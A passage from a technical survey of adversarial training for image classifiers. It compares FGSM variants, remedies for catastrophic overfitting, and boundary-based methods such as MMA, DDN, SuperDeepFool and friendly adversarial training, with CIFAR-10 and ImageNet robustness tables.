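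They argue instead that a random start shortens the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. With $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, the perturbation's average $\ell_2$ length is about seven eighths of FGSM's. Shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 had almost the same effect. With early stopping, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.35% for the shortened FGSM step, 45.60% for random-start FGSM and 36.35% for the full FGSM step.

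### Step length, direction and clipping

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli repeated the test of shorter FGSM steps without early stopping. They trained for 200 epochs at each step length and always tested at 8/255:

| FGSM step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 93.21% | 20.13% |
| 2/255 | 92.22% | 29.64% |
| 3/255 | 90.71% | 33.36% |
| 4/255 | 89.67% | 35.16% |
| 5/255 | 88.22% | 36.38% |
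| 6/255 | 91.91% | 0.11% |
| 7/255 | 90.27% | 0.03% |
| 8/255 | 89.78% | 0% |

Robustness increased with step size up to 5/255, but training collapsed beyond that. Clean accuracy rose by almost four points between 5/255 and 6/255, as if the network had gone back to training on clean images. A step of 7/255 had worked for Andriushchenko and Flammarion, but they used early stopping and a shorter schedule.

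Even if short steps prevent the collapse, DF∞-1 may take too few of them to do so. It takes short steps on images near the boundary, but a network with 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 has margins above 8 levels on almost half of the test images. On those images, a clipped DF∞-1 step is as long as FGSM's if the distance estimates are accurate. This could be why the plain version gained so little.

The direction of a perturbation matters as well as its length. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli took random-start FGSM perturbations and stretched them to the $\ell_2$ length of ordinary FGSM perturbations. At 8/255, training on these didn't collapse if the original step was at most $0.75\varepsilon$. With a shorter original step, the perturbation points more in the direction of the random noise, and it can be longer without causing a collapse. However, the network learns less from such examples. With stretched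 perturbations of equal length, its best robust accuracy was 34.05% for an original step of $0.25\varepsilon$ and 43.8% for $0.75\varepsilon$.

This may also explain why random-start DF∞-1 avoids collapse up to 16/255 but gives suboptimal robustness. If its DeepFool steps are short, random noise makes up most of the perturbation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli didn't test this explanation.

Their own improvement was to leave out the clipping in random-start FGSM. If $\varepsilon$ and the step are both 8 pixel levels and a coordinate starts at +5 and moves up, clipping removes 5 of the 8 levels that the gradient step added. Without clipping, the whole step remains and the perturbation can reach 16 levels. The table gives averages over five training runs:

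| Training method | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | PGD-50-10, 8/255 | PGD-50-10, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 69.21% | 41.19% | 20.41% |
| Random-start FGSM | 86.35% | 43.57% | 21.28% |
| Random-start FGSM without clipping | 82.66% | 47.56% | 25.63% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.34% | 46.63% | 26.04% |
| PGD-10 | 82.69% | 50.14% | 32.86% |

Leaving out the clipping raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 4 points and lowered clean accuracy by almost as much. It also raised the largest radius without a collapse from 8/255 to 11/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli don't report results without clipping for random-start DF∞-1. They selected the best checkpoint of each run by its robust accuracy on the test set, so all the figures are slightly too high, and those for FGSM come from before its collapse.

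de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, developed the idea further. Their N-FGSM adds random noise to the image, takes an FGSM step from the noisy image, and never clips the result back into the $\varepsilon$-ball. They usually draw the noise from $[-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon]$, while the unclipped variant of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli uses $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. They treat the noise as data augmentation rather than as part of the attack, so it doesn't have to stay within the attack's budget.

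N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness with about a third of the training compute. On ImageNet at 6/255, it reached 17.12% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 0.08% for FGSM, which had collapsed. Larger perturbations alone don't explain the improvement. When de Jorge and colleagues raised the training perturbation for random-start FGSM from 8/255 to 12/255, its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 46.08% to zero. They cite the thesis by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli but don't include DF∞-1 in their comparison.

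### Checking the step length on each image

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to the fixed length of the FGSM step. They too observed that shorter steps can fool a network that withstands the full step, and called this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they took the images that the network classifies correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and counted how many it misclassifies after a shorter step in the same direction, trying 100 lengths per image.

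In a run with random-start FGSM, the decision boundary became distorted at epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD-7 dropped sharply. The distortion disappeared at epoch 45 and the network recovered, but after epoch 72 the collapse was permanent. The squared norm of the input gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also shows a distorted boundary in an FGSM-trained network.

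This seems to conflict with the batch-by-batch results of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in which short steps became effective only after the collapse. But they tested only three lengths, so they could have missed narrow misclassified intervals that testing 100 lengths would reveal. The two groups also used different versions of FGSM.

Kim and colleagues' remedy fits the step length to each image, as DeepFool does, but finds it by trial:

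1. Compute a random-start FGSM step.
2. Run the network at evenly spaced checkpoints along the step.
3. Train on the first checkpoint that the network misclassifies. If there is none, use the full step.

If the network already misclassifies the starting point, they train on the clean image. Each checkpoint costs one forward pass and no backward pass.

In the two-class example after the collapse, the boundary is 4.5 levels away. Testing checkpoints at 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels would select the one at 6, which the network misclassifies, whereas DF∞-1 stops at 1.02 levels. A steep gradient near the image can't distort the checkpoint method's distance estimate, because the method tests the label directly.

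Kim and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with these results:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, three checkpoints | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
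| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

Their control experiment is the most direct evidence here for choosing a perturbation length for each image. They computed their method's average perturbation length in each epoch and used it as the radius for every image in random-start FGSM, but training still collapsed. The variation between images therefore mattered, not just the average length. However, the DF∞-1 collapse shows that varying the length isn't sufficient if the distance estimates are poor.

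Later comparisons were less favourable to the method. De Jorge and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each radius and dataset, and it still collapsed in some cases. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports that the method benefits from a larger training radius but remains less robust than the paper's own method. Absolute figures aren't comparable between studies. At a radius of 8/255, FGSM with GradAlign has a robust accuracy of 31.7% in Kim and colleagues' test, 46.63% in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's, and 48.14% in de Jorge and colleagues'.

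*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) gives another reason to vary the step length. It groups CIFAR-10 images by gradient size and trains a separate network on each group with random-start FGSM. As the step length increased, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. Such images may therefore need shorter steps. DF∞-1 does take shorter steps on them when the logit differences are equal, but these can be too short to fool the network.

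### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still proposing explanations and remedies, but none of the recent work discussed here appears to retest DF∞-1. *SORA* (2026) treats adaptive step sizes as one of the main families of remedies. One method in this family chooses the step size with reinforcement learning, and another, from 2025, sets it for each image based on how similar the input noise is to the gradient direction.

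*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that some one-step perturbations lower the loss they are supposed to raise. A few of these abnormal training examples appear before catastrophic overfitting, and penalising them prevented it with little extra computation. This warning sign might be harder to interpret with DF∞-1, which can also lower the loss on images that the network already misclassifies.

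*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) modifies FGSM by choosing the norm based on the gradient. Training requires only 2% more computation than with FGSM. With added noise and a consistency term, the method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) studies the network's weights instead of the attack. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network and a running average of those weights. Between two successive checkpoints, the network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 44% to 46%.

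Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%, so the training loss does almost nothing to push the optimiser back to the robust weights. To counter this, Pan checks accuracy under PGD-10 after every epoch and replaces the weights with their average when accuracy drops too far. Combined with a training loss that keeps the outputs for clean and perturbed images similar, this reset prevented collapse in every run and reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The reset didn't work with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

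Images whose true class had only a small lead in the logits tended to lose their robustness first. DF∞-1 takes its shortest steps on these images if their gradients are similar to those of other images. Training with DF∞-1 also collapses more slowly, which would leave more epochs to detect the collapse and reset the weights, but nobody seems to have tried Pan's method with DeepFool examples.

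## Later training methods that aim at the boundary

DF∞-1 uses a single linear step to find the boundary, and training on it fails once that step no longer reaches it. Other methods use more computation to find the boundary. Deep Defense includes the distance to the boundary in the training loss, while the others use the boundary to decide where to place each training example. All of them are open to the objection that an example at the boundary is weaker than the worst one within the test budget.

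### Differentiating through DeepFool

Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples treats the perturbation as a constant when it updates the weights. Yan and colleagues used such fine-tuning as a baseline for their method, Deep Defense, which treats the perturbation as a function of the weights. Each DeepFool step is a formula in the logits and their gradients, and both depend on the weights, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the whole perturbation. To compute it, they add layers that carry out the attack and share the network's weights, so that ordinary backpropagation also runs through the attack.

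Let $\rho$ be the length of DeepFool's perturbation divided by the length of the image. The training objective is

$$\sum_{\text{all}} L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{\text{right}} e^{-c\rho} + \lambda \sum_{\text{wrong}} e^{d\rho},$$

where the second sum runs over the images that the network classifies correctly and the third over those it misclassifies. The second sum gets smaller as margins grow. The third gets smaller as perturbations shrink, because on a misclassified image the perturbation may lead back to the true class, and the network should make that distance as short as possible.

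The exponential penalty concentrates training on images with small margins. When Yan and colleagues tried a linear penalty, a few very robust images dominated it, and images with small margins didn't improve enough. With $c = 25$, their setting for most of the smaller networks, the exponential penalty's gradient with respect to $\rho$ is 90 times as large at $\rho = 0.02$ as at $\rho = 0.2$.

The table compares Deep Defense with fine-tuning on stored DeepFool examples, using the same PGD budgets as before (0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10). Each pair lists the result for stored examples first and Deep Defense second. Distances are the average $\ell_2$ size of the C&W perturbations.

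| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | C&W distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.49% / 98.65% | 4.1% / 33.2% | 1.17 / 1.58 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.18% / 99.34% | 50.7% / 64.5% | 1.71 / 1.84 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 80.65% / 81.70% | 27.1% / 45.1% | 0.31 / 0.47 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 89.87% / 89.96% | 45.5% / 51.1% | 0.48 / 0.50 |

Deep Defense did better on every measure, though only slightly on NIN under C&W. On ImageNet, it increased DeepFool's average perturbation by about half on AlexNet and ResNet-18 without any loss of clean accuracy. For ImageNet, however, Yan and colleagues report robustness only against DeepFool, the attack used in training, and FGSM, a weak one-step attack.

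Deep Defense differs from the baseline in two ways. It differentiates through the attack, and it computes new perturbations as the network changes, while the baseline reuses stored ones. The new perturbations alone may account for much of the gain.

### A radius for each image

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, proved that the exact margin can be increased without differentiating through an attack. Let $f'$ be the highest rival logit minus the true class's logit, let $\delta^*$ be the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, and let $d$ be its length. In the $\ell_2$ norm, and under smoothness assumptions, the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

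$$\nabla_\theta\, d = -\frac{1}{\|\nabla_x f'(x + \delta^*)\|_2}\, \nabla_\theta f'(x + \delta^*),$$

where the right side treats $\delta^*$ as a constant. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the accompanying text draws the right conclusion from it.) Lowering the rival's lead at the boundary point therefore increases the margin.

For an affine classifier with $f'(x) = w^\top x + b$, this agrees with DeepFool's formula. The margin is $-f'(x)/\|w\|_2$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $-(x + r_*)/\|w\|_2$, where $r_*$ is DeepFool's step. Differentiating through the step and training at its endpoint therefore change the weights in the same direction. On a real network the two directions can differ, because DeepFool's perturbation usually isn't the shortest.

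Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training builds on this result. Its objective treats three groups of images differently:

- If the network misclassifies an image, MMA uses the ordinary loss on the clean image.
- If the network is right and the margin is below a threshold $d_{\max}$, the loss is one third from the clean image and two thirds from the example at $x + \delta^*$.
- If the network is right and the margin is at least $d_{\max}$, only the clean third remains.

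The clean third has a practical purpose. Without it, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

To estimate $\delta^*$, Ding and colleagues run PGD within a radius stored for each image, then search along the resulting direction for the point where the true class has a probability of one half. If the stored radius is 6 pixel levels and PGD succeeds, the search might find that point at 4.5 levels. The network then trains on that example, and 4.5 becomes the stored radius for the next epoch. If PGD fails at 6 levels, the search continues outwards. With more than two classes, the point may lie slightly before the boundary, because the network can still classify the image correctly when the true class has a probability of one half.

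The next table gives their $\ell_\infty$ results on CIFAR-10. An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under ten PGD runs against the network itself and 310 perturbations made for other networks. TRADES is a fixed-budget method that adds a penalty to the clean loss when the outputs for the clean and perturbed images differ.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
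| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon$ = 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon$ = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

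MMA is much less sensitive to its threshold than PGD training is to its radius. At $d_{\max} = 32/255$ it still produces an accurate network, whereas PGD training at 24/255 does no better than guessing. At 8/255, MMA's best result is less than a point above that of PGD training and almost six points below that of TRADES.

### DDN training

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, train with the ordinary loss, computed only on adversarial examples from their DDN attack. They run the attack for 100 iterations per image and shorten any perturbation whose $\ell_2$ norm exceeds a cap, which is 1 on CIFAR-10.

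The cap limits how far the method differs from fixed-budget training. If an image's margin is above 1, its training example lies at the cap, still on the correct side of the boundary. Only images with smaller margins get an example at the boundary.

DDN handles misclassified images without a special rule. It uses the true label, so it counts such an image as adversarial from the start and shrinks the search radius by 5% per iteration. After 100 iterations the radius has fallen from 1 to about 0.006, so the network in effect trains on the clean image.

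Rony and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and on DDN examples for another 30. Its clean accuracy was 89.0%, and it classified 67.6% of the images correctly at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 under the strongest of three attacks (C&W, DeepFool and DDN). A network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% in the same test.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit of DDN training. The Mądry network has the same clean accuracy, 87.3%, as the one trained with PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. If it is the same network, it was trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but tested in a different norm. In that case, the result doesn't show that near-minimal examples are better training data than PGD examples in the same norm.

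The gap between the two networks also depended on the test attack. Under DeepFool alone, they scored 69.9% and 64.7%, a gap of 5 points instead of 11.5, because DeepFool missed more of the Mądry network's adversarial examples.

### SuperDeepFool training

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues repeated this recipe with SuperDeepFool, which extends DeepFool with a projection step. They trained a WRN-28-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then on SuperDeepFool examples for 60 more. They limited the attack to 6 iterations and the $\ell_2$ norm of its perturbations to 2.6. The training objective again has no extra terms. If the network already misclassifies an image, the attack may push the image into the correct class, as DeepFool can.

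The network's clean accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 89.0% for the DDN-trained network. The median $\ell_2$ perturbations were also larger under most attacks:

| Test attack | DDN-trained | SuperDeepFool-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DDN | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| FAB | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| FMN | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| ALMA | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.73 | 1.01 |

The median perturbation is 38% larger under SuperDeepFool. ALMA, DDN and FAB show similar gains, so the network isn't just resistant to the attack used in training. FMN shows no gain, but its perturbations on the DDN-trained network are about twice as long as those of the other attacks, so it probably missed the nearest boundary there. The size of the gain is less certain, because Rony and colleagues had measured a median of 0.82 for their own network.

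AutoAttack gives a mixed picture. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used 1,000 images at each radius:

| Budget | DDN-trained | SuperDeepFool-trained | Difference, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_2$, 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% | 5.0 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% | 6.7 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% | 0.6 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% | 2.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 6/255 | 45.0% | 47.5% | 2.5 |
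| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% | 8.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 10/255 | 17.6% | 25.4% | 7.8 |

At 0.5, the usual $\ell_2$ radius, the difference is six images in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. The new network's accuracy also falls unevenly, by 3.4 points from 0.3 to 0.4 and by 11.6 from 0.4 to 0.5, so no single row is strong evidence. But all seven differences favour SuperDeepFool training.

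The attack may not explain the difference, because the SuperDeepFool network had a cap 2.6 times as large as the DDN network's and trained on adversarial examples for twice as many epochs. The comparison covers only publicly available networks and includes neither a DDN network with the larger cap nor a PGD network trained in the $\ell_2$ norm.

SuperDeepFool training made the network much less curved. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured curvature by how quickly the gradient changes relative to its size, and found an average of 74 for a standard network, 4.3 after DDN training and 1.7 after SuperDeepFool training. DeepFool's linear steps are more accurate when curvature is low, so the training probably helps the attack keep finding the boundary. The opposite seems to happen with DF∞-1 during the collapse.

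### Stopping PGD soon after the label changes

Friendly adversarial training gets near the boundary without estimating the distance to it. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced it as a version of PGD that stops early once the network misclassifies the example.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the rule for the number of steps as

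$$t_i = \min\left(t_i^{\text{flip}} + K,\ T\right),$$

where $t_i^{\text{flip}}$ is the first step at which the network misclassifies image $i$, $K$ is a number of extra steps, usually 2, and $T$ is the maximum. Suppose the budget is 8 pixel levels, each step is 1 level, $T$ is 10, and all steps go straight towards the boundary:

| Distance to the boundary | Steps | Final perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
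| 0 (already misclassified) | 2 | 2 levels |
| 2.5 levels | 5 | 5 levels |
| 4.5 levels | 7 | 7 levels |
| 7.5 levels | 10 | 8 levels |
| 12 levels | 10 | 8 levels |

Ordinary PGD would move all five images by 8 levels. Friendly training moves the vulnerable ones less. It also slightly raises the loss on misclassified images, whereas MMA leaves those images clean. As the network becomes more robust, the attack takes more steps to change the labels, so the training examples get stronger without a schedule. Stopping early also saves backward passes.

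Plain adversarial training minimizes the loss on the early-stopped examples. TRADES uses them in place of its usual adversarial examples when it penalizes differing outputs.

The argument for stopping early resembles the over-perturbation hypothesis of 2015. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* describes a problem it calls cross-over mixture, in which PGD examples from one class can end up among the images of another, making it hard for a network to fit both.

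### Are boundary examples too weak?

To withstand a test that allows perturbations of 8 levels, the network has to make $f'$ negative at 8 levels, and training on an example at 4 levels does this only indirectly. In the earlier example of a handwritten 1, the loss is about 0.7 just past the boundary at 4 levels but 2.1 at 8 levels. The min-max formula uses the worst example in the ball, and Rony and colleagues concede that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of that approach. But they argue that PGD training only approximates the maximum, so the methods should be compared by experiment.

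MMA has this weakness because a training image's adversarial loss disappears once its margin reaches $d_{\max}$, and nothing in the objective then pushes the boundary further out to allow for harder test images. Ding and colleagues therefore usually set $d_{\max}$ well above the radius at which they want robustness. With a threshold of 12/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 was three points lower than with PGD training at 8/255. Raising the threshold to 32/255 closed the gap.

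Their main reply is that training on a worst-case example can also reduce an image's margin, because lowering the loss at $\varepsilon$ doesn't necessarily increase the margin when $\varepsilon$ is larger than it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 8 levels and $f'$ is −2 at the image, 0 at 4 levels and 2 at 8 levels. An update that changes these values to −2, 0.5 and 1 lowers the loss at 8 levels but moves the boundary closer than 4 levels. If $\varepsilon$ is at most the margin, lowering the worst-case loss raises a lower bound on the margin.

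Two experiments support this. Ding and colleagues tracked the $\ell_2$ margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images and found that 37.8% were still below 0.05 after PGD training with a radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a threshold of 3. PGD training at 24/255 had failed, but it worked when they raised $\varepsilon$ gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs, reaching 58.36% clean accuracy and 41.13% robust accuracy at 8/255. But this schedule used the same $\varepsilon$ for every image, so avoiding large perturbations early in training can help even without a separate radius for each image.

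The theory concerns the margin of one training image after one update, and a larger average margin needn't mean higher accuracy at 8/255. In the MMA experiments, MMA training improves on PGD training at 8/255 mainly at larger test radii. At 16/255, for example, accuracy is 18.91% against 12.33%. TRADES, which uses a fixed budget, averages 30.46% over clean accuracy and all eight tested radii, against 29.39% for the best MMA network. These figures come from PGD attacks. AutoAttack lowered the Mądry network's score by three points, so a 0.7-point difference between MMA and PGD training could easily reverse under a stronger test.

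In the $\ell_2$ norm, AutoAttack has largely confirmed the published robustness. At a radius of 0.5, the DDN-trained network scored 67.5% on 1,000 images, almost exactly the 67.6% that Rony and colleagues had reported. Networks trained with MMA and SuperDeepFool scored 67.6% and 68.1%, although all three methods find the boundary in quite different ways. The MMA figure may be too high, because that network's score fell to 63.4% under the modified AutoAttack that includes SuperDeepFool.

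In the $\ell_\infty$ norm at 8/255, the DDN and SuperDeepFool networks score 29.6% and 38.1%, below the 44.04% that AutoAttack measured for the Mądry network. The first two networks weren't trained for that norm, so their scores are weak evidence of how well $\ell_\infty$ training on minimum-norm examples would work.

### Early stopping in tests, and current training

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, also stop PGD early, but only when testing finished networks. Their $\ell_\infty$ attack starts from the unperturbed image and uses a fixed step length. It stops working on an image in either of these cases:

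- The network misclassifies the perturbed image, which then counts as fooled.
- The perturbation is identical to an earlier one, and the image counts as robust.

Stopping the attack when a perturbation repeats does not weaken it, because this form of PGD has no randomness or memory. If it returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same steps forever. Doldo and colleagues tested 12 networks from RobustBench with up to 1,000 iterations per image and got exactly the same robust accuracy with and without the check for repeats. The check saved 42% to 96% of the iterations on ten networks and less than 2% on the other two.

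Stopping at a label change is harmless in a test, where only the label counts, but in training it changes the example that the network learns from. Doldo and colleagues suggest that early stopping could also speed up adversarial training, but they don't try it. With the usual ten steps, the check for repeats would probably save little, since the median robust image needed at least 33 iterations before its perturbation repeated or the attack ran out of steps. Most of the saving would come from stopping at the label change, which amounts to friendly training with no extra steps.

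Current $\ell_\infty$ training still relies mainly on fixed budgets. Most of the recent studies discussed earlier either use networks trained with ten-step attacks as a reference or modify FGSM. Among the 12 RobustBench networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, one has TRADES in its name and two have the names of diffusion models, which suggests that those two were trained partly on generated images. None is named after a minimum-norm attack, though a name is only weak evidence of how a network was trained.
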